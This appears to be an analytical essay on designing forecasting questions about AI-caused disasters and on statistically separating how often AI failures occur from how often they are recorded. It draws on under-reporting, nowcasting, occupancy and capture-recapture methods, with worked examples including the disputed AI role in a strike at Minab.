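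A grace period works less well when the source can choose when to publish. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT, a US television station, attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The public still had no report 271 days after the strike.

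Question writers can also publish two questions, one about the event and one about an official finding that it happened. If forecasters give the event a 30% chance and a correct official finding a 12% chance, they expect more than half of such events to go without a correct finding, which a single question would not show. However, someone still has to decide whether the event happened, and two questions divide the attention of forecasters, who may already be few.

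A question with graded outcomes offers several bands instead of Yes and No. On Manifold's question about thousands of deaths, the lowest band (under 100 deaths or $100 million in damage) had a 64% chance, and the highest (over 100,000 deaths or $100 billion) had 5%. These probabilities are far more useful than a single probability at one threshold. The site also displayed an average of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, but that average is close to meaningless. The lower bands contribute at most about 6,000 deaths or $6 billion to it, and the rest depends on the number the site assigns to the highest band, which has no upper limit.

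Severity bands don't settle who or what was responsible. One trader suggested that Eterevsky resolve borderline cases to a percentage, and Eterevsky was willing to consider 50% but thought finer grades too subjective. If a question resolved to 50%, a forecaster who said 50% would get a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who said 25% would get 0.0625, the same as if the answer had been No. Forecasters would learn to stay near 50% on any question whose resolution might be disputed.

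Expert panels can deal with cases that the criteria don't cover. Their members read the evidence, vote and publish their reasons. Panels cost money and, like forecasters, can't see classified records. Their answers also depend heavily on the members' views on responsibility. The law professor Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that it would be a mistake to blame the technology even if AI played a role in Minab, because the military's process for choosing targets was at fault. A panel of lawyers who share this view might answer No where a panel of software engineers would answer Yes. Forecasters need to know who is on the panel before they forecast, and the criteria should be about the AI's role in the events, not about blame.

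When a question will never be resolved, organisers can score forecasters against each other, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. Two groups work separately on the same question, and each person's score depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If people expect the other group to be careful and well informed, their best guess at its median is their own honest estimate of the truth.

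The method gives quick scores and needs no resolution source, but it can't correct an error that both groups share. It also penalizes forecasters for using private knowledge. Suppose an engineer has seen evidence that puts the chance of a hidden failure at 60%, but expects the other group, which hasn't seen it, to say 20%. The engineer will score best by saying 20%. The method is therefore a poor choice for concealed incidents, where the few people with good evidence matter most. It is better suited to distant risks for which everyone has similar information.

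### Rewriting the malfunction question

The malfunction question has a reasonable threshold of harm, so most of the changes concern cause and evidence.

| Original | Rewritten version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | Software in which a component trained on data produced the output at issue | Excludes ordinary flight-control software and the like |
| "precipitated by" | The harm would probably have stayed below the threshold without that output | States the comparison that the judge has to make |
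| "malfunction" | Separate outcomes for a faulty system and for a working system that people misused | Keeps cases like Minab from disappearing into No |
| "before 2032" | The event happens from 2027 to 2031, and evidence counts until the end of 2033 | Allows two years for investigations |
| No named judge | Five panel members, named when the question opens | Lets forecasters see who will decide |

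The new question would read: "From 2027 to 2031, what is the most serious role that an AI system will play in a single event that kills at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion (in 2021 dollars) of direct damage?" The panel chooses the first of these outcomes that applies to any event:

1. The system departed from its specification, and the harm followed from that.
2. The system worked as specified, but people gave it bad data, misused it or relied on it too much.
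3. Credible evidence suggests an AI role, but it is too thin for at least three panel members to agree on an outcome.
4. No such event is known.

A companion question would be whether, by the end of 2033, a government investigator, a court or a UN inquiry will publish a finding that an AI system contributed to such an event. It doesn't need a panel to resolve it, and it can resolve Yes as soon as a finding is published.

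A much older case shows the difference between a faulty system and a misused one. According to Crootof, the combat system of a US warship, the *Vincennes*, labelled an Iranian passenger plane as a fighter jet in 1988, and the crew shot it down despite contradictory data. The attack killed 290 people. If a trained AI system made that mistake today, the panel would probably choose the faulty system, although the crew also trusted the system too much. In Minab, according to Bloomberg, the wrong label was already in the military's records when Maven used them.

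If the new rules had covered 2026, the companion question would still be open, because the Pentagon would have until the end of 2028 to publish. Panel members who accepted Bloomberg's account and thought a slower process would have spared the school would choose the misused system. Those who agreed with Albergotti's sources that planners would have hit the compound anyway would conclude that AI made no decisive difference. Based on the evidence public in late November, the panel would probably not agree, and the strike would count as an event with too little evidence.

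A finding of too little evidence would still affect forecasters' scores, unlike an N/A. Each forecaster gives a probability to all four outcomes, and the score is the sum of the four squared errors, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. Someone who gave the outcomes 20%, 30%, 15% and 35%, with the 15% on too little evidence, would score about 0.98 if the panel made that finding. Someone who expected secrecy and gave that finding 50% would score much better.

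The rewritten question is slower and more expensive than the original, because forecasters might have to wait until 2034 for a score and someone has to pay the panel. Many people will also not bother to read the rules. The 80% from the original can't be carried over, because some of the people behind it may have been thinking of disasters like Minab, which the original wording would probably exclude.

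## Modelling occurrence and recording separately

A forecaster who believes that an AI failure has a 39% chance of happening can still be right to give only 13% on a question about it. Converting one figure to the other requires the expected number of events and the probability, q, that an event is recorded. Most of the methods below come from ecology and epidemiology, where researchers have the same problem with hidden animals and unreported patients.

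### From a rate to two forecasts

Call the expected number of events m. It equals the failure rate multiplied by exposure, so a fleet that has one serious crash per 20 million miles and drives 10 million miles has an m of 0.5. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the chance of no events is exp(−m), or 2.718 to the power of −m. The chance of at least one event is therefore:

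P(event) = 1 − exp(−m)

The recording probability is a product of three factors:

q = detection × attribution × disclosure

Each factor is conditional on the event having passed the previous step. Disclosure here means publication by the deadline. If the question's category might exclude some events, classification becomes a fourth factor.

Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, used a model of this kind to study tuberculosis in Brazil. If each event has the same independent chance q of reaching the record, the number of recorded events also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean mq. The number of unrecorded events follows another, with mean m(1 − q). So:

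P(recorded) = 1 − exp(−mq)

Suppose m is 0.5 and the pass rates are those from the invented example at the start, so q is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28.

| | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 0.50 | 39% |
| Recorded events | 0.14 | 13% |
| Unrecorded events | 0.36 | 30% |

In this model the numbers of recorded and unrecorded events are independent, so a No doesn't change the 30% chance of at least one unrecorded event. It lowers the chance that any event happened, recorded or not, only from 39% to 30%.

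A forecaster who gives 39% on the question about the record can expect a Brier score of 0.1306 × (1 − 0.3935)² + 0.8694 × 0.3935² = 0.183, while one who gives 13% can expect 0.114. Over many such questions, the first forecaster will score worse even if they understand the technology perfectly.

A No is also weak evidence about the failure rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2. With perfect recording, a year without reports would cut the chance of the higher value from 50% to 13%. With a q of 0.28, that chance would fall only to 37%.

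The Poisson assumption fails when one fault causes many failures, as a bad software release can. Suppose failures come in batches of five and the expected number of failures is still 0.5, so the expected number of batches is 0.1. The chance of any failure falls to about 10%. If each failure has a 28% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the chance that at least one in a batch is recorded is 1 − 0.72⁵, or 81%. The chance of a recorded failure is then about 8%, so the two forecasts differ by only about two percentage points. It therefore makes sense to ask early whether a technology's failures tend to come one at a time.

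### False reports

The model so far assumes that every report is true. If f is the expected number of reports that wrongly blame an AI system, the chance of a Yes becomes 1 − exp(−(mq + f)). With an f of 0.05, the 13% rises to 17%, and about a quarter of all Yeses would rest on false reports alone. The early news stories that wrongly described a Tesla in Spring, Texas, as driverless would have produced a Yes of this kind.

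Small error rates matter more when many people are looking. Ecologists use *occupancy models* to estimate the share of sites where a species lives from repeated visits to each site. *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors* (Royle and Link, 2006) simulated surveys in which the species lived at 60% of sites and observers visited each site five times. When observers had a 5% to 10% chance per visit of reporting the species at an empty site, a model that ignored these errors estimated that it lived at 69% to 82% of sites. Even at a 5% error rate, an empty site has a 23% chance of at least one false sighting over five visits.

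Observers visited 50 roadside stops 11 times each and recorded a small bird, the common yellowthroat, at 72% of them. A reanalysis that allowed for misidentification estimated that the bird occurred at 36% of the stops.

A forecasting question that accepts a report from any credible outlet has the same weakness. Each extra outlet raises q, because it might find an event the others missed, but it also raises f. Requiring an official finding instead lowers both q and f.

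### Late findings

Reporting delay lowers q. Suppose that 28% of events eventually lead to an official finding, that every finding takes 18 months, and that a 24-month question closes with no grace period. Only events in the first six months can count. These are a quarter of the total, so q is 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.07. With an m of 0.5, the chance of a Yes drops from 13% to 3.4%. If every finding took 25 months, as the NTSB's finding on BlueCruise did, a Yes would be impossible.

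The spread of the delays matters as well as their average. If they still average 18 months but follow an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few very long ones, about 45% of the eventual findings arrive in time and the chance of a Yes is about 6%. Forecasters should therefore work out what share of past delays would have been short enough to meet the deadline.

A similar correction works for counts that are incomplete because reports are still arriving. Epidemiologists call it *nowcasting*, or estimating the present total from the reports received so far. Stoner and Economou (2019), in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*, did this for dengue fever in Rio de Janeiro. Reporting is compulsory there, but a week's case count can take months to become final. They treated a week's count as complete after 26 weeks and used the completed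 weeks to learn how quickly reports arrive.

Insurers have long used a simpler version, the *chain-ladder method*, to predict claims that customers have yet to make. Suppose that in past months 30% of the eventual incident reports arrived within one month and 60% within two. At the end of June, a database has 27 incidents from April and 12 from May. Dividing each count by the share of reports expected so far gives estimated totals of 27 / 0.6 = 45 for April and 12 / 0.3 = 40 for May, a much smaller drop than in the raw counts.

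Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay model to driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. If the delays follow a lognormal distribution, as their parameters suggest, 59% of the incidents that eventually reach the news do so within a month and 88% within a year. A count of a year's incidents taken on 31 December would then contain about 77% of the eventual total, and dividing the count by 0.77 would estimate that total.

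Nowcasting works only while the pattern of reporting delays holds. The simple chain-ladder method assumes that the pattern never changes. Stoner and Economou review several models that let it change, but none of them could easily have predicted Tesla's batch of late reports, which came from a fault in its data collection. Nowcasting also estimates only the reports that will eventually arrive, so it can't correct for events that nobody ever reports.

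### Can a large disaster stay hidden?

Detection rises steeply with harm, so a common objection is that q hardly matters for the events people care about most, because nobody can hide a disaster. *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts* (Royle and Nichols, 2003) gives a formula that can be applied here. If observers have a chance r of noticing each animal, and N animals live at a site, the chance of finding the species there is 1 − (1 − r)^N. If the animals are instead people harmed by a failure, and each has a 5% chance of making it known, the chance of detection is 5% with one victim, 40% with ten and over 99% with a hundred.

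The formula assumes that victims act independently. If hidden software refuses loans to a hundred people, they may all be unaware that software was involved, and in that case the incident is no more likely to be recorded than if it had only one victim.

Attribution doesn't rise in the same way, because a disaster with a hundred victims may still have only one set of logs. Everyone knew about the strike on the school in Minab, but the part that AI played was still in dispute nine months later. Compare two invented disasters:

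| | Detection | Attribution | Disclosure | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty robotaxi drives into a crowd | 100% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| A secret military system contributes to a mistaken strike | 100% | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The objection holds for the robotaxi. For the strike, q is lower than the 28% assumed earlier for ordinary failures, because an army has more reason to withhold its findings than most companies have to hide a minor collision. So q should rise with harm, but it approaches 1 only where the AI system's role is clear and somebody outside the responsible organisation can publish it.

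A question that covers both minor and major events needs a separate m and q for each. Suppose forecasters expect 0.4 minor events, with a q of 0.2, and 0.1 major events, with a q of 0.6. The expected number of recorded events is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.14, so the forecast is again 13%. After a No, the chance of at least one unrecorded event is 30% overall, but it is 27% for minor events and only 4% for major ones. For someone who cares mainly about major events, the No is therefore more reassuring than the overall figure implies.

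### When the same doubt covers every event

Forecasters seldom know q, and the events in a question often share whatever makes it high or low. Suppose a developer has adopted one of two policies, and outsiders think each equally likely. Under the first, 56% of its failures reach the public, and under the second none do. The average q is 28%, as before, but the forecast differs:

| Expected events | P(recorded) if q is known to be 28% | P(recorded) if q is 56% or 0% |
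|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 12% |
| 10 | 94% | 50% |

If the expected number of events is 0.5, uncertainty about q hardly matters. If it is ten, a forecaster who uses the average q will be almost certain of a Yes when the true chance is 50%. A larger number of events doesn't make a Yes more likely if the same policy hides all of them.

Twenty questions about one developer's failures are not independent tests of a forecaster if they all depend on what that developer chooses to publish. One wrong guess about its disclosure policy can worsen all twenty scores.

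One event can also change q for another. For example, OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack uncovered the Medicare breach. Forecasters can allow for this by giving some weight to a scenario in which one discovery raises q for every event before it.

### Why a count can't supply both numbers

A count of past reports gives only the product of m and q, as in the two invented worlds that each had 28 published failures. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) notes that, at the extreme, any count is consistent with complete reporting.

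Years of data don't solve this unless something else is known. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) examines a family of models in which each period's count depends partly on earlier ones, as with an infectious disease. In these models, constant under-reporting produces the same pattern over time as full reporting of a process in which the influence of past counts fades more gradually. An estimate of q from that pattern therefore depends on assuming the right kind of fading.

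Statisticians can estimate the rate and q by starting with *prior distributions*, which state how likely they consider each possible value before seeing the counts. This is sensible if the priors rest on evidence, but if they are guesses, the estimate of q largely reflects the guess, and precise-looking software output can make that easy to miss.

Studies that compared case registers estimated that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of its tuberculosis cases in three successive years. No region had a complete count, so Stoner and colleagues still needed an informed prior distribution for the average reporting rate. They then used local conditions to estimate how reporting varied. They treated unemployment and crowded housing as influences on the disease, and prompt treatment as a sign of a well-resourced surveillance programme.

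The analyst has to assign each influence to m or q, because the model can't do this automatically. That would be difficult for AI incidents, because the number of chatbot users affects both. More users means more conversations that can go wrong, but also more people who might notice and complain.

Dividing reports by miles driven adjusts for exposure, but the result is still the failure rate multiplied by q, the share of failures that are reported. Mileage data can't be used to estimate q. Compulsory records help more, because they can bring q close to 1 for the events they cover. For instance, California's collision reports made it possible to test the AI Incident Database.

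### Audits and repeated searches

An audit estimates q directly. Suppose an auditor searches a random sample of a company's logs and finds 20 failures, 6 of which the company had published. The estimate of q is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. If the company published 28 failures in total, the true number is probably around 28 / 0.3 = 93, but the interval for q implies a range of about 52 to 235.

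The sample has to be random. If the auditor looks only at failures that customers complained about, the company will probably have published a larger share of them than of its failures overall, and the estimate of q will be too high.

Auditors miss things too, and occupancy models can estimate how much. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) analyses records from volunteers who listened for American toads at 29 wetland sites in Maryland. The volunteers visited each site about nine times on average and heard toads at 10 sites, or 34%. They often heard none on visits to sites where toads lived. From how often that happened, MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that toads lived at 49% of the sites, with a standard error of 13 percentage points.

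The same method could be applied to companies instead of wetlands. Suppose two reviewers separately examine the agent logs of 40 companies for break-ins. Each finds break-ins at 12 companies, and 6 companies are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that a reviewer finds half of the companies with break-ins. The true number is then about 12 / 0.5 = 24, although the two reviewers together found only 18. The other 6 or so are among the 22 companies where neither reviewer found a break-in, so each of those 22 still has about a 27% chance of having had one.

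The second reviewer must not see the first one's findings, and the logs must stay unchanged between the reviews. The number of reviews also matters. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, two visits gave reasonable estimates only if each had at least a 50% chance of finding the species, while 30% was enough with five visits.

News databases can't easily provide this kind of repetition. When ten articles cover one chatbot lawsuit, nine of the journalists probably read the first article, so the ten articles aren't independent detections.

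### Two lists that overlap

*Capture–recapture* also began with animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population was in the first. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients.

Suppose one list has 60 AI failures, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The second list contains 12 of the first list's 60, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all failures, the total is 40 / 0.2 = 200. The general formula is:

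Total = (first list × second list) / overlap = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists name 88 different failures, so by this estimate 112 are on neither. A common adjustment for small samples, which *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* applied to French hospital and drug-safety records, lowers the estimated total from 200 to 191. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted total is roughly 120 to 265, because the overlap of 12 could easily have been 8 or 17 by chance.

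The method can reveal severe under-reporting. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* compared phone surveillance for this condition, a sudden limb weakness, with hospital discharge records in one Italian region. Surveillance had found 0.54 cases per 100,000 children a year. The estimated true rate was 3.84, so surveillance detected only about 14% of cases.

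For the estimate to hold, the two sources must be independent, use the same case definition and cover the same period and area, and cases must be matched correctly, among other conditions listed in the French study. Matching AI incidents would be difficult because a redacted report may not show that it describes the same crash as a news story. If an analyst missed 4 of the 12 matches, the overlap would be 8 and the estimate would rise to 300.

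Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the editors of the second list copy 18 failures they had missed from the first. The second list now has 58 failures and the overlap is 30, so the estimate falls to 60 × 58 / 30 = 116. The true total is still 200 and the two lists still contain the same 88 failures, but the copying makes the second list look far more thorough than it is.

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured". They simulated a population of 200,000 with three lists, where people on the first two were sometimes passed on to the third. A model that assumed the lists were independent estimated the population at 154,400.

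Adding lists and fitting a more flexible model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Jones and colleagues also looked at real lists of people in England with drug problems, from treatment services, arrests and probation. Four different models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model led to the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible. In a second simulation of 200,000 people, the same rule gave 306,500, so the error can be in either direction. They advise choosing sources that don't pass cases to each other or, failing that, recording where each list got each case so that analysts can remove the copies.

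By that standard, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are a poor pair. Both collect news reports, so the same article can put an event on both lists. Even when they use different articles, both are likely to include dramatic incidents and miss dull ones. Both problems make the estimate too low, so it would be safer to treat it as a minimum.

The opposite problem arises when the two lists cover different kinds of failure. If one covers only failures in English and the other only failures in Japanese, the overlap may be close to zero and the estimate far too high. A better pair might be a company's own log review and complaints from customers who have never seen the logs, provided the reviewers don't use the complaints to decide where to look.

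### Do stable biases cancel out?

If the level of q is so hard to measure, forecasters might prefer to study trends. Mengesha and colleagues argue that "stable sources of bias and uncertainty cancel out" between periods, as long as the method of measurement stays the same. The model makes it easy to check this. The ratio of two years' expected reports is:

(m₂ × q₂) / (m₁ × q₁)

If q, the share of failures that are reported, is the same in both years, it cancels, and the ratio of reports equals the ratio of failures. Reports then give the correct percentage change but understate totals and absolute increases. For example, if failures rise from 100 to 150 and q is 28%, reports rise from 28 to 42. This is the correct 50% increase, but it includes only 14 of the 50 additional failures.

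Even a small difference in q can make a comparison misleading. Archaux, Henry and Gimenez (2012), in *When can we ignore the problem of imperfect detection in comparative studies?*, tested some ecologists' earlier claim that roughly equal detection was good enough for comparisons. They simulated two habitats with identical true abundance, each with 50 plots and an average of 50 animals per plot. When the chance of detecting an animal differed by only 4 to 8 percentage points, a standard test had a 50–90% chance of finding a significant difference between the habitats.

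More data increased the risk of false alarms, because larger samples can make even a small difference in detection statistically significant. The simulations with a low risk of false alarms had so few animals that they would probably have missed a real difference too. Archaux and colleagues also note that a comparison can be more reliable when detection is low but steady than when it is higher but varies.

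For AI incidents, a change of 4 to 8 percentage points in q from one year to the next would not be unusual. A new reporting law, a famous lawsuit or one very active volunteer could cause it. Mengesha and colleagues clearly state the condition that the method must stay fixed, but this isn't sufficient, because journalists could become twice as interested in chatbots even while an analyst runs the same search on the same database every January.

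Their calculation doesn't use the cancelling either. To estimate how likely their classification of the chatbot trend was, they drew random errors for each year's harm and exposure independently, although a bias shared by both years would have made the errors move together. This was more cautious than necessary if the bias was stable, but if q drifted in one direction, neither independent nor shared errors would have accounted for it.

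A change in reporting rules can reverse the trend in recorded incidents. In the invented example below, a fleet doubles its mileage from one year to the next and becomes slightly more dangerous per mile. Between the two years, the regulator stops requiring reports of some minor crashes, as NHTSA did in 2025.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100 million | 200 million | +100% |
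| Crashes per million miles | 5.0 | 5.5 | +10% |
| Crashes | 500 | 1,100 | +120% |
| Share that companies must report | 90% | 70% | |
| Reports | 450 | 770 | +71% |
| Reports per million miles | 4.5 | 3.85 | −14% |
| Reports per million miles, counting only what the new rule covers | 3.5 | 3.85 | +10% |

Crashes per mile rose by 10%, but the number of reports rose by 71%, and correcting that number for mileage but not for the new rule gives a 14% fall. The last row gets the right answer by applying the new rule to both years. This works only if the old reports contain enough detail to identify the crashes that the new rule leaves out, and if the mix of minor and serious crashes hasn't changed much.

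Real trends can also be too weak to detect. Abraham and colleagues found that monthly incident counts for automated vehicles were flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. They suggest that growing use, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and their explanation also assumes that q stayed constant while robotaxis went from a novelty to a regular subject of news coverage.

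### A procedure for forecasters

1. Write down the event and the record as two separate questions, using the resolution source's own definitions for the second.
2. Estimate m from a failure rate and an exposure figure. If the failure rate comes from past reports, divide it by the q that applied to those reports, or the model will count the missing events twice.
3. Estimate detection, attribution and disclosure in that order, each assuming success at the step before. Use separate values for minor and major events.
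4. Check a list of past delays and reduce disclosure by the share of events that would miss the deadline.
5. Add f if the source accepts allegations or early news reports.
6. Choose a low and a high value for m and for q, calculate both forecasts for each combination, and average them.

With no allowance for false reports and equal weight on each combination, the sixth step might look like this:

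| m | q | P(event) | P(recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 18% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 63% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 63% | 39% |
| **Average** | | **41%** | **15%** |

7. Submit the 15% if the question is about the record, and publish the 41% beside it for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.
8. If the question resolves No, recalculate before lowering m. In this example, the chance that an event happened without reaching the record is still about 30%.
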